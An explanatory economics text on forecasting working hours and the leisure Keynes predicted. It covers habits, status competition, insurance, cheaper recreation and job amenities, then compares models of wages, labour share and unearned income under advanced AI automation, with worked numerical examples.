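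Habits matter most when wages fall. Suppose a worker has come to regard 200 a week as the least she can live on. Under the subsistence formula, she works about 46 hours a week at a wage of 20 an hour, and 53 if her wage drops to 10. If automation cuts wages before it gives people any other income, they could work longer to keep the standard of living they are used to.

Becker and Rayo also explain why Keynes expected so much leisure. He took English gentlemen as a guide, and because they lived on land and investments, they felt an income effect with hardly any substitution effect. As a modern parallel, Becker and Rayo mention reports, without giving a source, that citizens of the Gulf states, who live mainly on oil revenue, work three to four hours a day. This is only an anecdote, but it comes from two critics of Keynes's forecast and suggests that he could be right about people who live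 on income from machines.

### Competing for position

Some goods are valuable because other people have less of them or none. Economists call them positional goods. Harford (2015), in *The rewards for working hard are too big for Keynes's vision*, gives the example of houses in pleasant areas with good schools and easy access to dynamic employers.

Suppose a hundred families want to live beside a good school, and the ten houses there go to the highest bidders. A family that cuts its hours on its own loses its house. If all hundred cut their hours by a fifth, the same ten get the same houses for less money. Each family therefore works longer than it would if they could all agree to work less. Higher productivity doesn't help, because it raises everyone's bid.

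Status competition should make working hours respond less to a wage rise that everyone shares, and more to anything that shortens everyone's week at once. Automation could strengthen this competition. As machines make manufactured goods cheaper, people may spend more of their income on things machines cannot make more of, such as good locations. But Harford's families are paying partly for access to employers, which would matter less if fewer people had jobs.

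The economist Benjamin Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, describes how goods can become necessities as they spread, even without envy. Nearly half of American households had a telephone by 1930. Now almost everyone has one, and a person without a phone is cut off from other people. Cars likewise became a necessity in cities that grew up around them. These new necessities raise *n* in the subsistence formula, so a higher wage shortens the working week by less.

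Becker and Rayo cite research showing that satisfaction depends on how much people spend compared with their peers and their own past. That is good evidence that people care about their relative position, but a forecaster also needs to know how many extra hours they would work to improve it, which studies of satisfaction don't measure. The historical record limits how large this effect could be, because people competed for status in the nineteenth century too, and on Friedman's figures the American full-time week still fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930.

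Long hours don't always bring status, either. The economist Richard Freeman writes in another chapter of *Revisiting Keynes* that "the workaholic rich replaced the idle rich" in the United States during the later twentieth century. If people came to admire free time again, competition for status could shorten the workweek.

### Wages that stopped growing

Friedman argues that Americans still work long weeks mainly because most people's pay did not keep up with output per head after 1973. Keynes had expected that it would. The average hourly wage of private-sector workers below supervisor level, outside farming, rose from 12.27 dollars in 1947 to 21.23 in 1973, in 2013 prices, but had fallen to 20.13 by 2013. Median family income grew by 2.8 per cent a year until 1973 and by 0.3 per cent afterwards. The working week stopped shrinking at about the same time, at around 39 hours.

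Rising inequality accounts for most of this gap between output and typical incomes. The share of output that does not reach households also grew. Replacing worn-out and obsolete capital took just under 10 per cent of American output in 1929 and just under 16 per cent in 2013, and defence spending rose from about 1 per cent to somewhat under 5.

If Friedman is right, a forecaster should project typical wages instead of output per head. With *v* at 0.2, a worker on 36 hours a week would work 24 if her wage rose eightfold over a century. Friedman calculates that median family income would rise about 3.5-fold in a century at its average pace from 1947 to 2012. If her wage rose by that much, she would work 28 hours. At the pace since 1973, median family income would rise only 1.3-fold, and the same rise in her wage would leave her working 34 hours.

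How sharply the American week stopped shrinking depends on the survey, however, since Boppart and Krusell's series shows only a slower decline after 1970.

A more serious problem is that free time grew most for the people whose pay grew least. *Cheap Thrills* (Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2020) reports that since 1985 leisure has increased most among less-educated Americans and stayed roughly stable among the more educated. If wages alone explained the change, graduates should have gained the most free time. Slow wage growth probably explains much of why the average working week stopped shrinking, but it doesn't explain who gained leisure.

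### Working without insurance

People also work to protect themselves against bad luck. Under what economists call perfect insurance, people having good luck would pay those having bad luck, so that luck no longer affected how much anyone could spend. Boppart, Krusell and Olsson (2024), in *Who should work how much?*, estimate that this would cut total hours by 7.7 per cent and raise output per hour by 9.6 per cent. Together, these changes would raise output by about 1.2 per cent.

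In an example using the MaCurdy utility function, two workers have the same tastes, with *s* at 1.75 and *e* at 0.5, and no savings. Either would work 40 hours at a wage of 20 an hour, but this year one can earn 10 an hour and the other 40 an hour.

| | Hours at 10 an hour | Hours at 40 an hour | Average hours | Output per hour | Weekly spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 45.9 | 34.8 | 40.4 | 22.9 | 459 and 1,393 |
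| Perfect insurance | 22.8 | 45.5 | 34.2 | 30.0 | 1,025 each |

Without insurance, the low-paid worker works the longer week because she is poor. With insurance, the two pool their earnings, so the low-paid worker works less and the high-paid worker, who hands over much of her pay, works more. Work shifts from someone who produces 10 an hour to someone who produces 40, so output rises even though total hours fall by 15 per cent. If the income effect were weaker and just cancelled the substitution effect (*s* = 1), the same insurance would cut hours by only 9 per cent.

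The example leaves out savings, which already give people some protection, and this is one reason the published estimate is smaller. People without insurance may also work more in good times to save for bad ones. Pijoan-Mas (2005), in *Precautionary Savings or Working Longer Hours?*, found that in his model a lack of insurance made people work 18 per cent more, and produce 12 per cent less per hour, than they would with full insurance. Moving to full insurance would then cut work by about 15 per cent, twice the estimate from Boppart and colleagues.

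Neither estimate is a forecast of what a government could achieve. An insurer cannot easily tell whether someone earns little because of bad luck or because she has decided to work less, and a scheme that pays people for earning little gives them less reason to earn. The direction of the effect could also differ in other models. If productive people who lack insurance build up large savings, they may eventually work less than they would with insurance.

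A forecast should treat better insurance as a one-off change in hours. A cut of 7.7 per cent would take a 36-hour week to about 33 hours, roughly the fall that the long-run historical trend produces in 20 years. If AI makes jobs less secure, people may instead work longer while they still can. A guaranteed income is partly a form of insurance, because it continues when wages stop. But the cash trials already include some of this effect, so adding it to their estimates would count that part twice.

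### Cheaper and better leisure

Free time has become cheaper to enjoy. After inflation, the price of recreation goods and services in the United States has fallen by about 0.75 per cent a year since 1900. Kopytov and colleagues note that a silent film ticket in 1919 cost about as much, in today's money, as a month of streaming.

To measure the effect on hours, they compared 41 countries' average growth rates using

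growth in hours = constant − 0.44 × growth in wages + 0.24 × growth in recreation prices

They estimated this together with two similar equations, one for spending on recreation and one for other spending. The spending data help to estimate the income effect. If people worked longer when their wages rose, their spending would rise by more than their wages, and it did not.

Wages grew by 2.45 per cent a year in these countries, which on this estimate cut hours by about 1.08 per cent a year. Recreation prices fell by 1.48 per cent a year, which cut hours by another 0.36 per cent a year, about a third of the effect of higher wages.

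Together, the two effects imply a fall in hours per person of about 1.4 per cent a year, but the actual fall was 0.32 per cent. The equation's constant accounts for the difference, which Kopytov and colleagues attribute partly to women taking jobs. When they estimated the equation for hours alone, the link with recreation prices remained, but in most versions the link with wages was close to zero. The evidence that cheap recreation reduces work is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much of the decline each cause explains.

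Other estimates vary widely. Kopytov and colleagues cite Owen, who put the share of the fall in American hours due to recreation prices at a quarter between 1900 and 1961, and Vandenbroucke, who put it at 7 per cent between 1900 and 1950. Kopytov and colleagues' own estimate for American men since 1979 is about 70 per cent. Men's median earnings hardly changed over that period, so wages can explain little of the fall in their hours.

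Recreation prices may also explain who gained free time. Less-educated Americans spend more of their recreation budget on audio and video products, which became much cheaper, while graduates spend a larger share on club memberships, lessons and tickets, which became more expensive. Across groups of Americans who differed in age, education and place, working hours fell more for those whose usual kinds of recreation had become cheaper.

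This affects the estimate of *v*, because Boppart and Krusell attribute the whole historical decline in hours, about 0.4 per cent a year, to rising wages. If recreation prices fell by 0.75 per cent a year and each 1 per cent fall reduced hours by 0.24 per cent, cheaper recreation accounts for 0.18 percentage points of that decline. The remaining 0.22 points imply a *v* of about 0.11 instead of 0.2. The calculation is rough because it applies an estimate from recent decades to a much longer period.

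The forecast stays the same if both trends continue, but it changes if wage growth speeds up and the trend in recreation prices does not. With wages growing by 10 per cent a year, a 36-hour week would take about 71 years to fall to 15 hours, compared with 46 years when *v* is 0.2. If AI also made entertainment get cheaper or better faster, the week would reach 15 hours sooner.

### Young men and video games

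Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2020) studied better leisure rather than cheaper leisure in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*. They used American time diaries for men aged 21 to 30, whose time on games and other recreational computing rose by 60 per cent between 2004–07 and 2014–17. Some of this rise could reflect more free time, for example from unemployment, so they first measured how men use extra free time. By comparing states and industries that recessions hit differently, they found that 1 per cent more leisure goes with about 2.5 per cent more recreational computer time.

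On that basis, the growth in young men's leisure explains a 22 per cent rise in computer time. Aguiar and colleagues attribute the other 38 points to better games and computers, assuming that people's enjoyment of sleep and personal care did not change. They estimate that the improvement made an hour of free time 2.5 per cent more valuable to young men, which cut their market work by 2.2 per cent. That is nearly half of the fall in the diaries but only about a fifth of the 10.9 per cent fall that the larger household survey recorded between 2000 and 2017, a period that started earlier than the one the diaries cover. Aguiar and colleagues found no such effect on older men and a much smaller one on women.

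Kimbrough (2019), in *Xboxes and Ex-workers?*, thinks weak demand for young men's labour is the more likely cause. Young men's gaming rose from 2.3 to 4.0 hours a week, but their time watching television and films fell by more. This does not refute Aguiar and colleagues, since people would switch to games if games improved. Two other findings are harder for them to explain. Gaming rose mostly among students and men without jobs, and men who had recently left a job did not spend significantly more time on it than men who still had one. Kimbrough suggests that it became more acceptable for men without jobs to play games into their twenties. The samples are small, however, because each diary covers one person's day.

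Someone also has to pay for this free time. According to Chicago Booth's *Video Killed the Radio Star*, 46 per cent of young men without jobs lived with a parent or close relative in 2000, and 67 per cent in 2015. Free housing works like unearned income. Better games would probably reduce work more among people with such support, so a forecast that combines generous payments with better entertainment should allow for a larger fall in hours than the payments alone would cause. The 2.2 per cent estimate is too small, and covers too narrow a group, to account for much of the trend in total hours.

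### Working for more than the pay

Work amenities are what people get from a job besides pay, such as structure, company, status and purpose. They can be worth a lot. Freeman notes that 40 to 60 per cent of American workers have dated someone from their office.

Suppose a woman earns 20 an hour and also gets amenities from each hour of work that she values at 5. She gives up 25 by taking an hour off. If her wage rises to 160, the amenities barely affect her decision. If automation pushes her wage down to 2, they matter more than the pay. If she values an hour of free time at less than 5, she will work that hour even without pay. Amenities may therefore have had little effect on how hours responded to rising wages in the past but could still have a large effect under full automation. A forecaster could not detect that later effect from any estimate of *v*.

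Jobs have also become more pleasant. Friedman reports that about 45 per cent of American workers were farmers or farm labourers in 1870, compared with about 1 per cent now, while professionals and managers went from less than 5 per cent to more than a third. He doesn't think this explains why the working week stopped shrinking in the 1970s, because the shift had begun long before. The shift may still have made people more willing to work long hours.

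Evidence from job loss suggests that work matters a great deal to people. Harford cites research that unemployment makes people far more miserable than the lost income would explain. In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, Ioana Marinescu cites a 2009 study by Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter that found losing a job significantly raises the risk of death. Marinescu thinks governments could replace the lost income more easily than the lost happiness and meaning. The cash trial in Texas and Illinois partly supports this view, since recipients were happier in the first year but not in the second.

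But people who lose their jobs also suffer a shock they did not choose, and they are out of work while most people around them have jobs. If most people worked little, much of the stigma of not having a job would disappear. Such a society might still face what the philosopher John Danaher, whom Marinescu discusses, calls the severance problem. When machines produce what people need, people's own efforts have less effect on the world, and they may feel they achieve less. Marinescu also notes that people in richer countries are less likely to say their lives have meaning, though this is only a correlation. Stevenson answers that people can find purpose without a job, for example in a garden or a knitting circle.

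Retirement resembles life in a leisurely society more than unemployment does, because retired people usually have an income and know others who have stopped working. Gethin and Saez find that pensions account for differences in how much old people work, which suggests that the amenities of work are not enough to keep many of them in a job. But some people retire because of illness or because their employer requires it, and choosing to retire does not prove that people are happier afterwards.

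### Unpaid work and how to count it

In *But I Like Doing This!* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans models workers who enjoy some of their tasks and spend unpaid time on them. For example, a designer whose contract requires 20 hours of paperwork and 10 hours of design a week might add eight unpaid hours of design because she enjoys it. In the model, these unpaid hours don't save the employer money, because the wage bill would be the same under a contract that priced the whole mix of tasks and led to the same work.

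The employer can require her to do a minimum amount of design, but it cannot make her do less than she chooses. If it wants her to do less, perhaps because the paperwork suffers, it has an extra reason to automate the design. Automation could then remove the part of the job she would have done without pay. Gans shows that a salary covering the whole mix of tasks avoids this problem.

Machines can also make work less rewarding without replacing anyone. In Gans's *Replaceable but Employed* (2026), workers care about producing something useful and about the difference they personally make. Once a machine can do the task, their contribution matters less, even if nobody uses the machine, and employers have to pay more to fill the same job. If this effect is strong, a forecaster cannot assume that today's work amenities will keep people in jobs after AI can do them.

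People would probably do some work unpaid, but few would do all of their present job for nothing. Someone might teach for ten hours a week because she enjoys it and still want pay for marking 90 essays. Enjoyment usually fades as the hours increase, so a willingness to work ten hours unpaid is weak evidence of a willingness to work forty.

Payroll records don't include the designer's eight extra hours, but a time diary would. Those hours should count as market work because they are part of a paid job. If she left the job and designed posters for friends, the same activity would count as leisure, while caring for a sick neighbour would count as home production.

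Work is hard to separate from leisure when people sell a little of what they make for pleasure. A retired accountant who paints for 30 hours a week and sells two pictures a year is technically working for pay. If millions of people lived on income from machines and sold a few human-made goods, working hours per adult might hardly fall even though nobody needed the money. Forecasters should therefore report separately the hours that people would keep working if the pay stopped. Researchers can ask about this in surveys, but people may not know the answer until they face the choice.

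## Projecting wages and capital income under advanced automation

Most people will still need to work for pay unless income from machines becomes large and reaches them. A forecast of working hours therefore has to project both wages and capital income, which is what owners earn from machines, buildings and other property. Capital income is the main source of the unearned income, *T*, in the earlier examples.

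The labour share determines how much capital earns for every dollar of wages. At a labour share of 60 per cent, capital earns 67 cents. At 10 per cent it earns 9 dollars, and at 1 per cent it earns 99. Forecasting the wage also requires a forecast of output per worker. If output per worker doubles from 100 to 200 while the labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent, average pay rises from 60 to 90 and capital income per worker rises from 40 to 110.

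*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would lower the American labour share again while raising the average wage, though some sectors could lose. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, the labour share falls once AI can easily substitute for people, but the wage falls only if AI can substitute for them even more easily. In both models, people still do much of the work. The forecast for later decades depends mainly on whether any tasks remain that only people can do.

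### Bottleneck tasks

A bottleneck task limits total output until someone automates it. A restaurant with unlimited food and one cook can serve only what the cook has time to prepare. Jones and Tonetti (2026) call such tasks weak links in *Past Automation and Future A.I* and assume that the whole economy works this way.

The strength of the bottlenecks depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, output stays finite even if machines do some tasks in unlimited amounts. If tasks that now account for a share *s* of total costs became unlimited, output would be multiplied by

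(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American output. With σ at 0.5 the exponent is 1, so unlimited software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of only 2 per cent. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is 0.9 per cent.

They put cognitive work at a third of output and then suppose that AI does all of it, in unlimited amounts. Output rises by about 19 per cent if σ is 0.3 and by 50 per cent if it is 0.5, and it more than triples if σ is 0.75. A forecast of AI's effect on growth is therefore very sensitive to σ, which economists can estimate only from past data.

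Bottlenecks also affect who gets paid. When machines make something abundant, its price drops, and if σ is below 1, spending on it shrinks too. With σ at 0.5, a tenfold rise in software relative to output would cut software's share of spending to a tenth of its previous level. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones shows that computers' share of American business income has stayed between about 3 and 4.5 per cent since the mid-1980s, although computers are now almost everywhere.

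Farming is an older example. In the eighteenth century 80 to 90 per cent of American workers farmed, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026). Machines have since replaced nearly all of them, but income per worker has risen about 25-fold, and the machines' owners did not get most of it. A pound of corn costs about 10 cents at the farm and a pound of corn chips about 4 dollars, largely because people still do much of the work in between. The commentary concludes that workers should hope AI is far better than they are at whatever work it takes over. A machine that is only slightly better replaces workers without making the product much cheaper, and its owner collects a larger share of income.

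Workers in bottleneck tasks gain most from this process. Suppose cognitive workers, manual workers and owners of capital each receive a third of income, and AI then does all cognitive work at no cost. With σ at 0.3, output rises by 19 per cent and is split equally between manual workers and owners, so each group's income rises by 78 per cent. Total wages still fall by 11 per cent, because cognitive workers earn nothing until they find other work. If they move into manual jobs, they push down pay there until employers buy more equipment for them to use.

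Automating part of a job can also raise pay for the rest of it. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only one of their tasks. By contrast, he expects Uber drivers' pay to fall because AI can do everything they do.

#### Three long-run outcomes

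Improving machines that already do a task lowers capital's share of income, as with computers, while automating more tasks raises it. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the outcome depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If machines can never do about 3 per cent of tasks, capital's share eventually falls to zero and workers receive all income. Growth then slows to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their tasks. If machines become able to do every task within a finite time, capital's share rises to 100 per cent and growth explodes. In an intermediate case, the tasks left to people dwindle but never run out, and capital's share stays at about 37 per cent.

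A forecaster cannot tell from the next few decades of growth which of these outcomes is coming. If automation continues at its past pace, the three growth paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent above its old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Income becomes infinite because nothing in the model slows growth once machines can do every task, and the result is not a literal forecast.

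The historical evidence for bottlenecks is fairly good. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, however much the existing machines improved. The weak point is their measure of automation, for which they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines did each one in each year. If automation was really half as fast as these estimates imply, machines improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6.

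Critics mostly dispute the speed. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects automation to come earlier than Jones does, and so predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040.

### Automation against the supply of machines

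Fast automation can push wages down before machines can do everything. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computers improve, machines can do harder tasks. The paper uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task people can.

Automating another task spreads the existing machines over more tasks and crowds people into fewer. Korinek and Suh measure machines in units that do as much work as one person. If machines can do a share Φ of tasks, labour is scarcer than machines, and earns more, only while

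machines per worker > Φ/(1 − Φ)

Their simulated economy starts with 4.6 machines per worker and 61 per cent of tasks automated. At that level of automation, labour stays scarce as long as there are at least 1.6 machines per worker. At 82 per cent, it takes 4.6. If automation rises further without more machines per worker, some people have to do tasks that machines could also do, and an hour of work earns the same as an hour of machine time.

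Suppose the worker who earns 20 an hour lives in this economy and nobody builds more machines. Her wage drops to about 17 when machines can do 70 per cent of tasks, about 9 at 80 per cent, and about 7 from 82 per cent onwards. By then output is 31 per cent higher than at the start, capital income is three times as high, and her wage is 64 per cent lower. New machines would raise her wage by making labour scarce again, so how her wage changes over time depends on whether firms build machines faster than they automate tasks.

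Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of this race.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks that need people shrinks by 1 per cent a year | Rises roughly in line with output, which grows by 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | Rises slightly, then collapses before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | Collapses after about 3 years |
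| Burst of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but some remain very hard to automate | Collapses, then starts to recover around year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, output growth settles at 18 per cent a year, while the wage stays at its new low. A machine brings in the same income as a worker, so capital income per dollar of wages equals the number of machines per worker, which doubles about every four years.

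These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not predictions. The wage falls as far as it does partly because Korinek and Suh assume that AI never makes people better at the tasks left to them. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) includes both that improvement and the shrinking number of tasks, so labour income near full automation depends on which changes faster.

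Korinek and Suh also varied the model in several ways. If a tenth of income goes to owners of a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, the wage peaks after about 10 years even under business as usual. If AI also speeds up research, the wage can take off along with output, although the labour share still falls. A government that wanted the fastest wage growth could hold back automation from about year 14 of the baseline scenario. Wages would then keep growing instead of collapsing, but output would eventually be a tiny fraction of what it could have been.

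### The wage under full automation

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) concludes that once AI can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing, a worker's wage approaches the value of the computing power needed to replace them.

Suppose that replacing an hour of a worker's labor takes 10 units of computing power, and each unit can produce 3 dollars of output elsewhere. Hiring her for an hour frees those 10 units, so an hour of her work is worth 30 dollars. No employer would pay more than that, because a machine would be cheaper, and competition between employers would stop her wage from staying below it.

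If the economy has 100 such workers and *Q* units of computing power, output per hour is

3 × (*Q* + 10 × 100)

In this formula, adding computing power no longer makes an hour of work more valuable, so the wage stays at 30. Workers receive half of all income when *Q* is 1,000, 10 per cent when it is 9,000, and 1 per cent when it is 99,000.

Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can do about 10^21 operations a second and that matching one human brain takes between 10^15 and 10^18. Matching eight billion brains would take roughly 8,000 to 8 million times today's computing power. If computing power doubled every two years, it would reach that level in 26 to 46 years, and only then would the labour share fall to about half. This would happen sooner if AI needed fewer operations than a brain for the same work, or if computing power grew faster.

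People might still do some work even then. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, which the economy can grow without, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics. Machines end up doing all the bottleneck work, with or without people alongside them. Owners of computing power might never automate some supplementary work, because that power earns more elsewhere. But the pay for that work cannot rise above the cost of automating it, so people could keep these jobs without their wages growing.

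#### Why wages could still be higher than today

Restrepo proves that, in his model, total wages never fall below their level before AI. Suppose the average wage were 20 an hour before AI and 15 afterwards. A group of workers could go back to the old methods without AI and produce 20 an hour each. The rest of the economy would lose only 15 an hour for each of them, so total output would rise. But competitive firms in the model already arrange work to produce as much as possible, so the average wage must be at least 20. The result covers workers as a group, so people with particular skills can still lose.

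Restrepo's result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because the two start from different economies. Restrepo's workers begin with no machines, while Korinek and Suh's begin with 4.6 each. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage falls to exactly what workers would earn doing every task by hand. The return on machines is about three times as high after the collapse as before it, so workers in an AI-free zone could not afford the equipment they use today. Restrepo's proof therefore doesn't guarantee that wages will stay above today's level.

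A better reason to expect higher wages is that AI could also do scientific research. In Restrepo's model, the resulting improvements in technology multiply the value of everything, including an hour of work. If computing power grew by 10 per cent a year, and ideas became harder to find at a moderate rate (a β of 2 in the model), technology and wages would each grow by 5 per cent a year and output by 15 per cent. Because wages would grow more slowly than output, the labour share would still fall towards zero.

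Korinek and Juelfs (2022) are more pessimistic in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, because the cost of machines that can replace workers caps wages and keeps falling. If replacing a worker costs 1 billion dollars today and the price halves every two years, in about 40 years it reaches 1,000 dollars, their example of the cost of keeping a person alive. People would still have a comparative advantage in something, as poorer countries do in trade, but the wage for that work might not cover their food.

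The disagreement is largely about whether land, energy or materials limit production. If they do, the owners of machines that use them more efficiently can outbid other people for them, and Restrepo acknowledges that his proof then fails. He thinks the loss would be small because AI would also increase the supply of land and energy. He also shows that the combined income from wages and scarce resources would still rise, though this helps a worker only if she owns some of the resources.

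### Human-made goods

So far the models have treated a meal or a song as the same product whoever makes it. Human-made goods are goods and services that people value because a person provides them, such as live music. The economist Philip Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), shows that even a mild taste for them could send the labour share towards 100 per cent. In his example a person's satisfaction is

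10 × (1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods she has, *L* is the amount of human-made goods, and e is about 2.718. Machine-made goods can give her up to 10 points and human-made goods only 1, so she could live well without any human-made goods.

Prices follow the value of one more unit, which is 10 × e^(−*K*) for machine-made goods and e^(−*L*) for human-made ones. The example holds *L* at 1, because the number of people is limited, while *K* keeps growing as machines produce more.

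| Machine-made goods per person (*K*) | Share of spending on human-made goods |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 8 | 93% |
| 10 | 99% |

When *K* doubles from 5 to 10, the value of one more machine-made unit falls to about 1/150 of what it was. People have all the machine-made goods they could want, so they spend nearly all their money on each other's performances and company. Growth models usually leave out this possibility because they represent all output as a single product, used both for consumption and for building more machines. Consumers could still want human singers even if machines built other machines without human help.

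#### Reasons for doubt

Trammell thinks the labour share will probably fall anyway, partly because other things besides human-made goods will stay scarce. Natural beaches, historical artefacts, minerals and patented products are limited too, and the money could go to their owners instead of to workers. Mining alone is 1.2 per cent of American output, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6 per cent.

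People also spend money on contests, where the aim is to have more than a rival. If both sides in a lawsuit double their spending on AI lawyers, neither becomes more likely to win, but either would hurt its chances by cutting back alone. Marketing, cybersecurity and weapons can work the same way, so people could keep spending a large share of income on machines however plentiful machines became. Some people may also always want more of certain things that machines provide, such as extra years of life or money for good causes.

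Time is another limit, because a concert takes an evening that a listener could spend on something else. In a second formula, Trammell lets each person divide her time between human-made and machine-made experiences. If a full day of machine-made experiences becomes worth more to her than a full day of human-made ones, she spends no time on the human-made ones, even if they are free. Shorter working hours would ease this limit only a little. Someone who cut her work week from 40 hours to 15 would have 97 free waking hours instead of 72, but she could spend the extra hours on machine-made experiences too.

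New products reduce the share of spending that goes to existing ones. Coca-Cola's original drink had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth now because rivals invented other drinks, even though its maker can limit supply to keep the price up. Trammell expects intelligent machines to invent alternatives to human performers in the same way. The rich might compete for status by hiring people, but they could also compete by owning the most capital, which would raise capital's share of income.

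The arguments about time and contests are more convincing than the one about soda. People drink Coke mainly for the taste, which rivals can approximate, but they watch a chess champion partly because she is human. Trammell concedes that people still spend more on watching humans play than on watching computers. Even if he is wrong about the labour share, most workers might not benefit, because a few star performers could earn most of the money.

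#### Three conditions for human-only jobs

Korinek and Juelfs use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that people reserve for humans, and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They set out three conditions for such jobs to survive once machines can do them more cheaply.

1. Customers can tell a human from a machine. A robot priest could imitate a human one well enough, perhaps making a few deliberate mistakes.
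2. Customers still prefer the human when the machine is as good or better. People might stop insisting on human judges if machines gave fairer verdicts, or on human drivers if machines killed fewer people.
3. People have enough income, from work or capital, to pay for human services.

A live football match easily meets the first condition, while counselling by text message may not. Labelling laws could help with the first condition but not the second. Restrepo doubts that the preference would survive in medicine, and asks whether parents would refuse a far better machine doctor for a sick child because it lacked a human touch.

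The third condition makes demand for human-made goods depend on who owns the machines. If ordinary people have little income, demand for their services depends on what a few owners want to buy. Even if all three conditions hold, wages will stay above the cost of living only if there are enough of these jobs.

### The paths side by side

The last column of the table compares average capital income with the average wage, but a typical household's capital income may be far from the average. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country that imports its AI, such as Britain. In the model, foreign owners collect licence fees worth about an eighth of the country's output and end up with about 70 per cent of its capital. These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but a forecaster who gives every household an equal share of capital income needs to explain how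 households would come to own the capital.

| Model | Wage | Labour share | Unearned income relative to the wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, machines never do some tasks | Rises, eventually only as fast as people improve | Rises towards 100% | Falls towards zero |
| Jones and Tonetti, human tasks dwindle but never run out | Rises with output | Steady at about 63% | Steady at about 0.6 |
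| Jones and Tonetti, machines do every task | Rises until machines are cheaper at every task, which then caps it | Falls to zero | Rises without limit |
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | Rises about 2% a year | Falls slightly | Rises slowly |
| Korinek and Suh, burst of automation | Falls, then recovers from about year 9 | Falls, then partly recovers | Rises, then partly falls back |
| Korinek and Suh, AGI within 5 or 20 years | Ends about 64% below its starting level | Falls towards zero | Rises without limit |
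| Restrepo, full automation | Levels off at the cost of replacing the worker, or keeps rising if AI does research | Falls towards zero | Rises without limit |
| Trammell, simple example of human-made goods | Rises relative to the price of machine-made goods | Rises towards 100% | Falls towards zero |
| Trammell, what he expects | Could rise or fall | Falls slowly towards zero | Rises slowly, without limit |

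## Calculating the income needed for people to stop working

If most of a country's income came from machines, most people could live without much market work, but only if enough of that income reached them. Korinek and Juelfs use a model of one person to calculate how much would be enough. The model includes her hourly wage, *w*, her weekly unearned income, *T*, and the least she can spend and survive, *n*.

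### Four situations

Her wage and unearned income together put her in one of four situations.

| Situation | Condition | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot survive | *T* + 112 × *w* is less than *n* | Working every waking hour would not cover her needs |
| Works from need | *T* is less than *n*, but work can cover the rest | She works at least (*n* − *T*)/*w* hours |
| Works from choice | *T* is more than *n*, and *w* is above her reservation wage | She could live on *T* but prefers to earn more |
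| Does not work | *T* is more than *n*, and *w* is at or below her reservation wage | She lives on *T* |

Suppose she needs 200 a week to survive. With no unearned income and a wage of 2 an hour, she has to work 100 of her 112 waking hours. Below about 1.79 an hour, she cannot survive. With 300 a week of unearned income, she survives whatever her wage is, and she works only if it exceeds her reservation wage.

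Korinek and Juelfs's formula for the reservation wage is

reservation wage = *v*′(112)/*u*′(*T* − *n*)

The numerator is what one hour of free time is worth to her when all 112 hours are free. The denominator is what one more unit of spending is worth to her when she lives on *T* alone. A larger *T* shrinks the denominator, which raises the reservation wage. If *T* doesn't cover her needs, her reservation wage is zero.

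The formula applies only if the first hour of work, apart from the pay, makes her worse off. Korinek and Juelfs point out that in some standard models, including the MaCurdy function, it does not, so people in them always work a little, even for tiny wages. A forecaster who uses the MaCurdy function has therefore ruled out in advance that anyone stops working.

### A worked example

To get numbers, take the logarithmic utility function from the subsistence model and set *n* to zero:

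utility = ln(*c*) + *b* × ln(112 − *h*)

Her spending, *c*, is now *w* × *h* + *T*, so the condition for her best choice of hours is

*w*/(*w* × *h* + *T*) = *b*/(112 − *h*)

Rearranging gives

*h* = (112 − *b* × *T*/*w*)/(1 + *b*)

If she works 37 hours when *T* is zero, *b* is 75/37, or about 2.03, and the formula becomes

*h* = 37 − 0.67 × *T*/*w*

*T*/*w* is her unearned income, *T*, divided by her hourly wage, *w*, which gives that income in hours of pay. She stops working when it reaches about 55 hours, so her reservation wage is about *T*/55. At a wage of 20 an hour, she starts with 740 a week.

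| *T* as a share of her original earnings | *T* per week | Hours of work | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 37 | 740 |
| 50% | 370 | 25 | 862 |
| 90% | 666 | 15 | 960 |
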